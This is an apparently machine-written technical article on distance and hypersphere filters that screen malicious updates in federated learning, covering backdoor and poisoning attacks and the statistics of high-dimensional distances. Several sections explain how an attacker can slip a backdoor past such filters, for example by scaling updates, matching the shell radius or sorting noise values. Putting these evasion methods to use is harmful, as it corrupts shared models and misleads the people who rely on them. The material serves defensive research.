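# Hypersphere and distance-based outlier detection for filtering malicious model updates

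## Shared training and the decision a filter has to make

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typing make good training data but are often too private or too large to upload. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses of federated learning including next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the bank WeBank.

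The coordinator never sees the clients' private data, so it cannot check whether a client's changes came from real training or from someone who wants to spoil the model. It can, however, compare what the clients send. Each contribution is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space, and its distance from other points is easy to compute. A common defence draws a ball around the contributions that look honest and treats anything outside as suspect. This is called a hypersphere filter because the surface of a ball in many dimensions is a hypersphere.

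### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, break a round into three steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current model w to all clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client i starts from w and adjusts it on its own data by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce the model's error. It ends with its own version wᵢ and returns the difference, gᵢ = wᵢ − w. This difference is the update.
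3. The coordinator combines the updates into a single vector g and moves the model: the new w is w + αg, where the learning rate α sets the size of the move.

For the third step, McMahan and colleagues averaged the clients' vectors, weighting them so that a client with 200 training examples counts twice as much as one with 100. This rule, federated averaging, is still the most widely used, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). The vectors are long. One small image network in the 2016 experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, so every client returned that many numbers in every round.

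Notation varies between papers. The symbols below mostly follow *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an early and widely used analysis of distance-based defences.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | clients that send an update in a given round |
| f | malicious or faulty clients among those n |
| d | parameters in the model, and so entries in each update |
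| gᵢ | the update from client i |
| c | centre of the ball |
| R | radius of the ball |
| σ | spread of honest updates, per entry: the expected squared distance of an honest update from the honest mean is dσ² |

### Why one bad update is enough

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which sum to 4.0. The fifth client can make the average −10 by sending −54, since (4.0 − 54)/5 = −10. It can make the average +1,000 by sending 4,996.

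Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same arithmetic works in any number of dimensions and for any weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight. The attacker takes the result it wants, subtracts everyone else's weighted contribution, and divides by its own weight. It doesn't need to know the other updates precisely. An attacker who guessed that the four honest updates were all zero would send −50 and get −9.2, which is close enough for most purposes. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that relies on this. Honest updates are small late in training, so the attacker just multiplies the change it wants by a factor that cancels the dilution from averaging.

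Researchers disagree about how much this matters in deployed systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked plain averaging with shares of compromised clients that they consider realistic, and training still converged. With one client in ten thousand sending crafted updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. They interpret these results as robustness. A ten-point loss from so few clients is hardly harmless, but it is far short of the total control that is mathematically possible. Sampling probably explains much of the gap, because at that share, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised client if each round samples 50 clients.

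### Faults, sabotage and backdoors

Bad updates can be accidental as well as malicious. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists bugs in data pipelines, noisy labels and unreliable devices among the ordinary causes. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through fault or malice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a detector cannot distinguish accidental corruption from a deliberate attempt to degrade the model, which is why f counts both.

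Deliberate degradation, or an untargeted attack, aims to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78% to 82% under one. The operator may never notice the loss because they have no benchmark for what the model could have achieved.

A backdoor attack gives a model a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, without affecting general accuracy. In the usual example, an image classifier labels cars correctly, except that it labels a green car "bird" when the picture contains a small visual mark. The trigger can also be a natural feature, so that the classifier labels every green car "bird" with no mark added. Sun and colleagues give a commercial example, in which a text model suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

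Backdoors are hard for a distance filter to catch because the attacker wants to change little about the model. In experiments from *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), attackers who controlled a tenth of the devices got a backdoor past anomaly detectors by sending updates that looked and behaved much like honest ones.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples and lets the normal software compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the device and writes the update directly. Model poisoning is stronger because some updates cannot arise from any data. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose slope in either variable is always 0 or 1. No choice of data will produce a slope of 50, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter that value.

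### What the attacker knows

Research on defences usually assumes a powerful attacker. In the work of Cao and colleagues, the attacker controls a set of clients, either fake accounts or hijacked real ones, but not the coordinator. It can send any vector from those clients in any round. In their milder setting, the attacker knows only the data and updates on its own clients, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rate. In the full-knowledge setting, it also knows every honest client's data and updates and the rule the coordinator uses to combine them. *ProDiGy* (2025), a recent distance-based defence, assumes full knowledge and lets the malicious clients plan together, as Blanchard and colleagues did eight years earlier. An adaptive attacker uses such knowledge to design updates to evade a particular filter.

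Researchers assume the attacker can read every honest update because a defence that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones. Hardly anyone expects a real attacker to have that much access.

The assumed share of malicious clients is easier to dispute. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that work on untargeted poisoning typically assumes 20% to 50%, while they put the practical maximum at about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Matching a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean buying 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 per device. The argument is weaker for a consortium of ten hospitals, where one malicious member is already 10% of the clients. For that setting, they argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make model poisoning unlikely, but this is a judgement about institutions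 rather than a measurement.

### Why an honest majority

Most of the theory assumes f < n/2. A short proof in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows why. Suppose half the clients report data whose correct answer is −1 and the other half report data whose correct answer is +1. A sound rule must output something near −1 if the first half is honest, and something near +1 if the second half is. The coordinator receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same output, which cannot be near both values.

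The proof applies when the coordinator has no information besides the clients' updates. A coordinator can avoid this limit by keeping a root dataset, a small set of trusted examples from which it computes a reference update each round. Using fewer than 100 such examples, Cao and colleagues trained a digit classifier to 4% test error while 60% of the clients were malicious and colluding, the same error that plain averaging reached with no attack. This works only if the root dataset does not differ too much from the clients' data.

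Without a root dataset, the coordinator has to guess f, the number of malicious clients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when the guess, f̂, is wrong. If f̂ is too low, a rule that is robust to f̂ attackers can have unlimited error. If f̂ is too high, the rule still works but is less accurate. The best achievable worst-case squared error, relative to the variance of the honest updates, grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂), where n is the total number of clients. With 100 clients of which 10 are malicious, that factor is 0.125 for a correct guess and 0.8 for a guess of 40.

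Honest clients must also be the majority in every round, not just in the whole population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) derives an approximation for the probability that a random round fails this condition. Applied to a large population in which 10% of clients are malicious, the approximation gives a round of 50 clients about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being at least half malicious. For a round of 10, the chance is about one in 600, so the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is about 80%. Such a round does not necessarily ruin the model, but according to *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), when malicious clients are the majority, no rule that uses only that round's updates can reliably separate them from the honest ones.

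### The ball, and what to do outside it

A hypersphere filter accepts update i if

‖gᵢ − c‖ ≤ R

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The centre c might be an average of the updates, a median or the reference update from a root dataset.

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) describes a working filter that runs when an earlier check raises an alarm. The coordinator measures how far each client's model is from the previous global model, fits a normal distribution to those distances, and excludes outliers using a three-standard-deviation rule. An update is the client's model minus the global one, so this distance is the length of the update, and the filter accepts updates inside a ball centred at zero.

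A filter can either reject an update outside the ball or clip it. Clipping pulls the update straight towards the centre until it touches the boundary, replacing gᵢ with c + R(gᵢ − c)/‖gᵢ − c‖. In the five-client example, with c = 1.0 and R = 0.5, rejecting the −54 leaves four honest updates with an average of 1.0. Clipping changes the −54 to 0.5, so the average of all five updates is 0.9.

Rejection looks better than clipping only until the attacker learns R. The attacker can then send 0.5 from the start, which both rules leave unchanged, so both give 0.9. Sun and colleagues argue the same for balls centred at zero, where discarding long updates and clipping them are equivalent defences against an attacker who knows the threshold. The rules still differ for honest clients, since rejection discards an honest update of 1.8 while clipping counts it as 1.5.

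Sun and colleagues also tested clipping on digits from 3,383 writers. In every round, one of the 30 clients was an attacker trying to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a maximum of 5 stopped it only with added noise.

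This filtering assumes that the coordinator can inspect each update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the updates, prevents such inspection.

### Counting the errors

A filter that rejects faces four possible outcomes for each update. "Positive" here means flagged as malicious.

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update | true negative | false positive |
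| Malicious update | false negative | true positive |

The false positive rate is the share of honest updates that the filter rejects. *MUD-PQFed* (2022) describes it as the probability that the filter misidentifies a benign client as malicious. The false negative rate is the share of malicious updates that the filter accepts. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the filter rejects 12 updates, 8 malicious and 4 honest. The false positive rate is 4/90, or about 4.4%, and the false negative rate is 2/10, or 20%. Overall accuracy is 94%, but a filter that accepts every update would score 90%.

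Neither rate measures harm. In the five-client example, the attacker's 0.5 is a false negative, but it moved the average by only 0.1. The rates do show the tradeoff in choosing R. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* describes this tradeoff for any rejection threshold. A large threshold misses anomalous updates, and a very small one flags honest updates because data and training vary naturally from client to client.

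That variation can be large, since clients' data sets usually differ in distribution. Such data are called heterogeneous or non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"). McMahan and colleagues stressed from the start that one person's phone does not represent all users. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, warn that when the differences are severe, honest updates may look like outliers even before any attacker joins.

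## How distances behave when an update has millions of parameters

Honest updates differ even when every client's data comes from the same source, because each client trains on its own sample. The simplest model treats an honest update as a common mean μ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d entries. With this model we can calculate how large a malicious change can be while the update stays inside the ball. Real updates are less regular, and a correction for unequal variation comes later. For now, we assume that the coordinator's centre c equals μ.

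### Honest updates form a thin shell

In any one entry, the squared deviation of an honest update from the mean averages σ² and has variance 2σ⁴. The squared distance from the mean is the sum of d such terms, so its mean is dσ² and its standard deviation is σ²√(2d). Relative to the mean, that is a spread of √(2/d), which shrinks as the model grows. Taking a square root halves a small relative spread, so the distance itself is about σ√d, with a standard deviation of

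σ√d × ½√(2/d) = σ/√2.

The d cancels. However many parameters the model has, an honest client's distance from the mean varies by only about 0.7σ.

For a model with d = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.001, the typical distance is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.0007, so about 99.7% of honest updates lie between 0.998 and 1.002 from the mean. They fill a thin shell and leave the inside of the ball empty. Vershynin proves a similar result in *High-Dimensional Probability* without assuming Gaussian noise. If the entries are independent, have equal variance and don't have heavy tails, the thickness of the shell stays constant as d grows.

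Almost no samples fall near the mean, even though the Gaussian density is highest there, because the region around the mean has so little volume. In a million dimensions, a ball of radius 0.999 has less than one part in 10⁴³⁴ of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

Honest updates are also further from each other than from the mean. The difference between two of them has variance 2σ² in each entry, so their distance is about σ√(2d), or 1.41 in the example. The University of Edinburgh's *Lecture 4* (2019) derives the same distance from Pythagoras' theorem. Two independent deviations from the mean are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, so they form the short sides of a right triangle, each of length σ√d. In the example, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001. A sketch on paper that bunches honest updates in the middle of a circle is misleading, because they are close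 to neither the centre nor each other.

### How large a shift can pass

Now let an attacker send the mean, plus noise that looks exactly like an honest client's, plus a shift of length s in some direction of its choosing. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the shift, so the squared distance from the centre is about dσ² + s². Suppose the filter accepts squared distances up to three standard deviations above the honest average. A typical malicious update reaches that boundary when

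s² = 3σ²√(2d), or s ≈ 2.06 σd^¼.

In the example this gives s ≈ 0.065. Even at that shift, the noise leaves about half of the malicious updates slightly inside the boundary, so the filter misses them. Catching 98% of the malicious updates would require a shift of about 0.084.

A shift of 0.065 is 65 standard deviations along its own direction. A coordinator who knew that direction could measure along it alone and flag anything beyond 3σ, or 0.003. On the other hand, 0.065 is only 6.5% of an honest client's ordinary distance from the mean. The two descriptions drift further apart as models grow:

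| Parameters | Typical honest distance | Shift at the boundary | Shift as a share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10σ | 6.5σ | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100σ | 21σ | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000σ | 65σ | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,600σ | 366σ | 1.2% |

As d grows, the attacker gains room if σ stays fixed but loses room if the total distance stays fixed, so high dimension does not always weaken the filter. The percentages still make the filter look stronger than it is, because honest noise mostly cancels when the coordinator averages many updates, while colluding attackers can all push in the same direction.

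Against this attack, a more sophisticated test would not do much better than a hypersphere if the shift could point in any direction and the noise looks like that of honest updates. Kim (2026), in *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors*, gives the limit for detecting a shift of unknown direction in Gaussian noise. For fixed error rates, no test can reliably detect every shift smaller than a constant times σd^¼, and a test based on squared distance achieves that rate.

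### Updates that sit too close to the centre

An attacker does not have to add honest-looking noise. Without noise, the update's distance from the centre equals the size of the shift, s, so a ball of radius 1.002 accepts any shift up to 1.002. That is about 1,000σ, compared with 65σ for an attacker who adds noise.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) built an attack of this kind in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. The attacker averages the honest updates, which removes most of their noise, then adds a large value to a single entry and submits the result from every malicious client. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimated that the largest value the attacker could add grows like √d against rules that choose updates by Euclidean distance. The previous calculation gave d^¼ because it assumed that noise made up nearly all of the attacker's distance.

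Many low-noise updates are easy to catch because their distances fall outside the range of honest updates. An update with half the usual noise and a shift of 0.3 has a distance of √(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.58. This is far inside the ball, so a filter with only an upper limit accepts it, but a filter that also requires a distance of at least 0.998 rejects it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes a two-sided test of this kind, which accepts points near the shell and flags those too far from it on either side. A filter that searched for improbable points instead would miss these updates. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the exact centre of a Gaussian has a higher density than almost any real sample from it.

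*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence based on the shell. Clients add Gaussian noise to obtain differential privacy, which limits how much an update reveals about any one training example. The coordinator therefore knows σ in advance, and it can use zero as the centre because the noise is much larger than the useful part of each update. It rejects any update whose squared length differs from σ²d by more than 3σ²√(2d). It then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the update's entries with the expected bell curve.

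The attacker can still get past a lower limit on distance by replacing the missing noise with more shift. An update with 80% of the usual noise and a shift of 0.6 has a distance of √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0, exactly on the shell. *Secure-CHG* (2026) makes a related argument about pairs of updates. If the attacker matches the length of an honest client's deviation, the malicious update's distances from honest updates are of the same order as the honest updates' distances from each other. The paper ties the problem to late training, when honest updates shrink towards zero, but shrinking can't be the cause because scaling every update by the same factor leaves all the comparisons unchanged.

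The test on the entries rules out the crudest versions of this attack, in which one entry holds the whole shift and the rest are unusually small. But an attacker can also take a valid set of noise values and rearrange them to match the harmful update, putting the largest value where the update has its largest entry, and so on. Both checks give the same result whatever the order. Xiang and colleagues argue that rearranging the values must fail because there are d! possible orders, but the attacker only has to sort the values, which is quick even for a million of them.

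A further stage in the same defence can stop the sorted update by checking its direction. The coordinator computes its own gradient from a root dataset with as few as two examples per class, and favours updates that point the same way. Xiang and colleagues also needed this stage because an attacker can pass the first checks by hiding a small malicious component under ordinary noise. With both stages, their defence remained effective when up to 90% of clients were malicious.

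### When losing direction matters

A distance reduces a million numbers to one, so it can be the same for very different changes to a neural network. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that two updates can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every entry or enormously in one. In the example, a distance of 1.0 could come from a difference of 0.001 in each of the million entries or from a difference of 1.0 in a single entry.

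The loss matters most when the attacker concentrates its shift. Among a million honest Gaussian entries, the largest deviation is rarely more than about 6σ, so a coordinator who checks the largest entry can flag a single-entry shift of about 0.006. That is less than a tenth of the smallest shift the ball can detect. *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (2022) gives σ√(log d) as the general rate for detecting the largest entry of a shift. Between 10,000 and a million parameters, √(log d) grows by about 22%, while d^¼ more than triples.

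Dimension also matters when individual contributions are so noisy that few point in a useful direction. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression, with one gradient per training example. In high dimension, an honest example's gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction the model should move, while a poisoned one can point exactly where the attacker wants. A poisoned example can therefore mislead the model about √d times as much as an honest one helps it, where d is the number of parameters.

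Hoang proves that this can defeat two standard defences, clipping and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients). With H honest and P poisoned examples, attackers can make any model they choose a resting point for training once the number of parameters, d, is at least 169H²/P². For one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. The theorem assumes that honest examples point equally in all directions, that they greatly outnumber the parameters, and that attackers can choose their inputs freely. The basic asymmetry carries over to federated learning, but the numbers don't carry over directly because a client's update usually combines many examples, which cancels much of the noise.

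Changing the threshold cannot recover this information, because distance-based rules use only the relative distances among updates (*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, 2026). Recovering it requires a different measurement, such as an angle, a separate distance for each layer, or a projection onto chosen directions.

### Effective dimension

The calculations so far used the same variance for every direction, but variances differ in real training. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) found that the variances of gradients computed from random batches of data follow a power law, with a few directions varying a great deal and a long tail of directions varying less and less. The pattern appeared across different batch sizes, network depths and widths. A client's update accumulates many such gradients and also reflects that client's data, so its pattern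 may differ, but its variance is very unlikely to be equal in a million directions.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the honest updates, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Their sum, written tr(Σ), is the average squared distance of an honest update from the mean. If the updates are Gaussian, the variance of that squared distance is 2tr(Σ²), which is twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The relative spread is then √(2tr(Σ²))/tr(Σ). This equals √(2/d_eff), the earlier formula with a new dimension in it, if

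d_eff = tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

This is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. It equals d when all directions have the same variance, and 1 when all the variation lies along a single line. A matrix's rank is the number of directions with any variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the effective dimension as a softer version of rank, because a direction that varies only a little adds only a little to the count.

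The shift at the three-sigma boundary becomes √3 × (2/d_eff)^¼ times the typical honest distance. The table keeps d at a million and the typical distance at about 1.0, and changes only how the variance is distributed:

| Distribution of honest variance | Effective dimension | Standard deviation of distance | Shift at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.065 |
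| Half of it in 100 directions, half in the rest | 400 | 0.035 | 0.46 |
| kth largest variance proportional to 1/k | 126 | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The fairly mild assumption in the second row makes the shell fifty times thicker and the passable shift seven times longer. A filter with its boundary set from the first row, at 1.002, would also reject nearly half of the honest clients in the second row.

For an attacker in that second row, the choice of direction also matters. A shift of 0.46 is about 6.5 standard deviations of ordinary variation along one of the 100 busy directions and about 650 along one of the quiet ones. The ball treats the two shifts almost alike because its radius is the same in every direction and is determined by the busy ones. *Minimax estimation of functionals in sparse vector model with correlated observations* (2024) reports a worst-case detection limit on the order of tr(Σ²)^¼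 for a fixed Σ, and the ball's boundary scales the same way. But that limit is for the worst direction, and a filter that rescales by variance can detect much smaller shifts in quiet directions.

If a coordinator estimates Σ from the m updates received in a round and applies the formula, the resulting effective dimension can never exceed m. With 50 updates, the coordinator cannot distinguish an effective dimension of 400 from one of a million this way. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), which tracked the ratio while fine-tuning speech models, used five sampled gradients at a time, so its values had to lie between 1 and 5. The coordinator could instead use the spread of the distances. A standard deviation of 3.5% of the typical distance suggests an effective dimension of about 400, and 0.07% suggests a million, provided that malicious updates haven't distorted the sample. A single measurement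 may become outdated, because in several of the speech-model runs the gradients' energy moved between components before settling into a stable pattern.

When only the largest variance is known, tr(Σ)/λ₁ gives a lower bound on the effective dimension. Lecture slides from Columbia University use an equivalent quantity to bound the thickness of the shell. In the second row of the table, this lower bound is 200, while the true effective dimension is 400.

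### Do distances lose their meaning?

Many papers on federated learning warn that distance stops working in high dimension. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, write that Euclidean distance "becomes meaningless", and *FL-OA* (2026) treats this "curse of dimensionality" as a central obstacle to auditing updates. Huang and colleagues rely on a theorem by Beyer and co-authors about the relative contrast of a set of points, defined as

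(D_max − D_min) / D_min,

where D_max and D_min are the largest and smallest distances from a reference point. If the variance of the distance, relative to its mean, goes to zero as d grows, the contrast goes to zero too. The nearest and furthest points end up almost equally far away.

The theorem is correct, and the shell is an example of it. Among 100 honest updates in the million-parameter model, the furthest is only about 0.35% further from the mean than the nearest. This makes it hard to find the closest match in a database, but it helps a filter detect an update that does not belong, because the honest updates all have nearly the same distance. An update with honest-looking noise and a shift of 0.3 has a distance of 1.044, which is only 4.4% more than usual but 62 standard deviations from the honest average.

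The theorem also depends on a condition that real updates may not meet. If the effective dimension stays at 400 no matter how many parameters the model has, the distances keep a relative spread of 3.5%, and the contrast among 100 honest updates is about 20%. A low effective dimension therefore preserves contrast but makes the filter less sensitive, which is a good reason not to use contrast to measure how well a filter works.

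Huang and colleagues propose Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each entry, as a better choice. They show that the gap D_max − D_min is larger for Manhattan than for Euclidean distance by a factor on the order of √d, but Manhattan distances are also larger by about the same factor. In the Gaussian example, the typical Manhattan distance from the mean is 798 with a standard deviation of 0.60, a relative spread of 0.076%, which is close to the Euclidean 0.071%. For a shift spread evenly over all entries, the three-sigma boundary is about 0.067 for Manhattan distance and 0.065 for Euclidean distance. Manhattan distance is much worse for a shift in one entry, with a boundary of about 1.8.

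The defence combined Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and weighted them according to each round's updates. It worked well in experiments, holding a backdoor's success rate to 3.06% under an attack that targets unusual inputs and keeps its updates short. These results don't depend on the geometric argument for Manhattan distance being right, because real updates aren't Gaussian and several measurements can catch what one misses.

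More direct evidence comes from split learning, a related method in which the client runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. A malicious server can send back gradients that steer the client's layers towards leaking private data or learning a backdoor. To detect this in *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), the client first trains a copy of the whole network on 1% of its data to collect examples of honest gradients. It then scores each gradient from the server by local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around the gradient with the density around its neighbours. The client raises an alarm when most of the last ten gradients look like outliers.

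A method built on nearest neighbours detected all three existing attacks in every one of 100 runs on each of four image data sets, although Erdoğan and colleagues had expected the curse of dimensionality to hurt it. It raised no false alarms on the two simpler sets, but it raised them in 2% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Both rates fell to zero when the client set aside more data for the reference gradients.

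On CIFAR-10, honest gradients were on average closest to one another, while malicious gradients were further from the honest ones and further still from each other. Two shells of different sizes produce this order. If malicious updates have the same mean as honest ones but 1.5 times the noise, the typical distances in the running example are 1.41 between two honest updates, 1.80 between an honest and a malicious one, and 2.12 between two malicious ones. The two groups would overlap heavily on a two-dimensional plot, but they hardly overlap in a million dimensions if each group's variance is the same in every dimension.

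The malicious servers in these experiments had a different training goal from an honest server, which gave their gradients a different spread. One variant averaged the honest and malicious goals to avoid detection, but the client still detected it in at least 98% of runs. None of the attackers adjusted its gradients to match the distances the detector measured, although an attacker who knows the shell's radius can do this.

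## Choosing what to measure and where to put the centre

A coordinator designing a filter first has to choose whether to measure the whole update, one layer, a projection onto a few directions, or only the update's direction. It also needs a centre to measure from. Unless it has trusted data of its own, it has to estimate that centre from updates that may be malicious.

### What to measure

Measuring fewer parameters reduces the noise. In the million-parameter example with equal variances, the smallest shift that a three-sigma ball detects falls from 0.065 for the whole vector to 0.021 for a layer of 10,000 parameters, if the shift lies within that layer. But a filter on one layer places no limit on the other 990,000 parameters.

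Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, chose to measure the last layer. They trained ten copies of a small image network on unevenly divided handwritten digits and found that the last layer differed most between clients, which they attributed to the clients' different mixtures of digits. Their defence, CosDefense, computes the cosine similarity between the global model's last layer and the last layer of each update. It uses the absolute value as the client's score and rejects every client whose score is above the round's average.

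With 30 of 100 clients malicious and ten sampled per round, CosDefense reached 83% accuracy on digits and 52% on CIFAR-10. Krum, a rule that selects the update with the closest neighbours, ended at about 10%, no better than guessing. This setup puts Krum at a disadvantage, because about a third of rounds contain four or more malicious clients, and Krum's theoretical guarantee covers at most three in ten. CosDefense also has a flaw, because it rejects clients with above-average scores. Unless all scores are equal, it therefore rejects at least one client in every round, even when there is no attack.

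A projection reduces each update to its components along k chosen directions. If the coordinator measures 100 directions and they contain the whole shift, the boundary falls from 0.065 to 0.0065. If the directions are random, the projection typically keeps only √(k/d), or 1%, of the shift's length, and the boundary rises to 0.65. Random projection saves computation but makes the filter ten times less sensitive. An attacker who knows the directions can also avoid them. Choosing useful directions is a learning problem, and some filters train a feature space to solve it.

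Cosine similarity measures direction alone:

cos θ = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A cosine threshold is also a hypersphere filter if the coordinator scales every update u and the centre v to length 1. Then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos θ, so accepting updates with a cosine of at least 0.5 is the same as accepting those inside a ball of radius 1 around v.

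The scaling discards length, so an attacker can multiply an update by a thousand without changing its score. Noise also pushes the cosines between honest updates towards zero. If honest updates in the million-parameter example share a common part of length 0.1, their cosines are about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.001. That is clearly different from zero, but a filter that required a cosine of 0.5 would reject all of these updates.

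*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the signs of an update's entries, because carefully crafted updates can pass filters based on medians and distances. Suppose the honest values of every entry average 0.2σ, so that about 58% of them are positive. An attacker who subtracts 0.5σ from this average sends −0.3σ in every entry. This update is only half as far from the mean as a typical honest update, but all its entries are negative. Signs don't measure size, so they work best alongside a distance.

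### One ball, different centres

Suppose five clients send updates with two entries each: (1, 1), (1.2, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1), (1.1, 1.0) and (5, −3). Only the last is malicious, but it moves the mean to (1.84, 0.2). The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each entry separately, is (1.1, 1.0).

| Update | Distance from mean | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.16 | 0.10 |
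| (1.2, 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | 1.30 | 0.22 |
| (1.1, 1.0) | 1.09 | 0 |
| (5, −3) | 4.50 | 5.59 |

A ball of radius 1 around the mean accepts only (1.2, 0.9) and rejects the other three honest updates along with the malicious one. A ball of the same radius around the median accepts all four honest updates, which average (1.05, 1.0), and rejects the malicious one.

A radius of 1.5 would make the mean work as a centre in this case, but not against attackers who cooperate. Blanchard and colleagues point out that some attackers can pull the mean away while another submits the mean itself. If a sixth client sends the current mean, (1.84, 0.2), the mean doesn't move and the new update is at distance zero from it. The median moves only to (1.15, 0.95), which is 1.02 from the new update and leaves it just outside the original radius.

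The simplest centre is zero. No client can move it, and the coordinator only has to compute the length of each update. This choice assumes that honest updates are short and that harmful ones need to be long. In this example, the radius must be at least 1.5 to accept all the honest clients. But a ball around zero that accepts (1.1, 1.0) also accepts (−1.1, −1.0), which would push training backwards. The ball around the median rejects that update because it is 2.97 from the median.

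### Medians

The coordinate-wise median needs an honest majority and costs little more than the mean, since the coordinator only has to sort n numbers for each parameter. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed it along with the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest few values of each entry and averages the rest. Suppose n clients have N examples each and a share α of the clients are malicious. For gradients with bounded variance and skewness, the error of a model trained with the median is on the order of

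α/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N,

leaving out constants and the effect of dimension. The terms reflect the malicious clients, ordinary sampling error, and skew, which separates a median from a mean. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and α = 0.1, each term is 0.01. The trimmed mean avoids the 1/N term but needs a stronger assumption about the tails of the gradients.

Treating entries separately lets small errors accumulate. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if we know only that the variance in any direction is at most σ², the median's worst-case error grows like σ√(αd), while the best possible rate is σ√α. In the million-parameter example with 10% malicious clients, these rates give 0.32 and 0.0003, ignoring constant factors.

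The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, about (1.10, 0.99) in the five-client example. Every update pulls on this point equally hard, however far away it is. Minimising squared distances would instead give the mean, which distant updates influence more than near ones.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, use this property to limit the damage. If at least a share 1 − α of the updates lie within r of some point, the geometric median lies within

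2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) × r

of that point. This is 2.25r when 10% of clients are malicious and 6r when 40% are.

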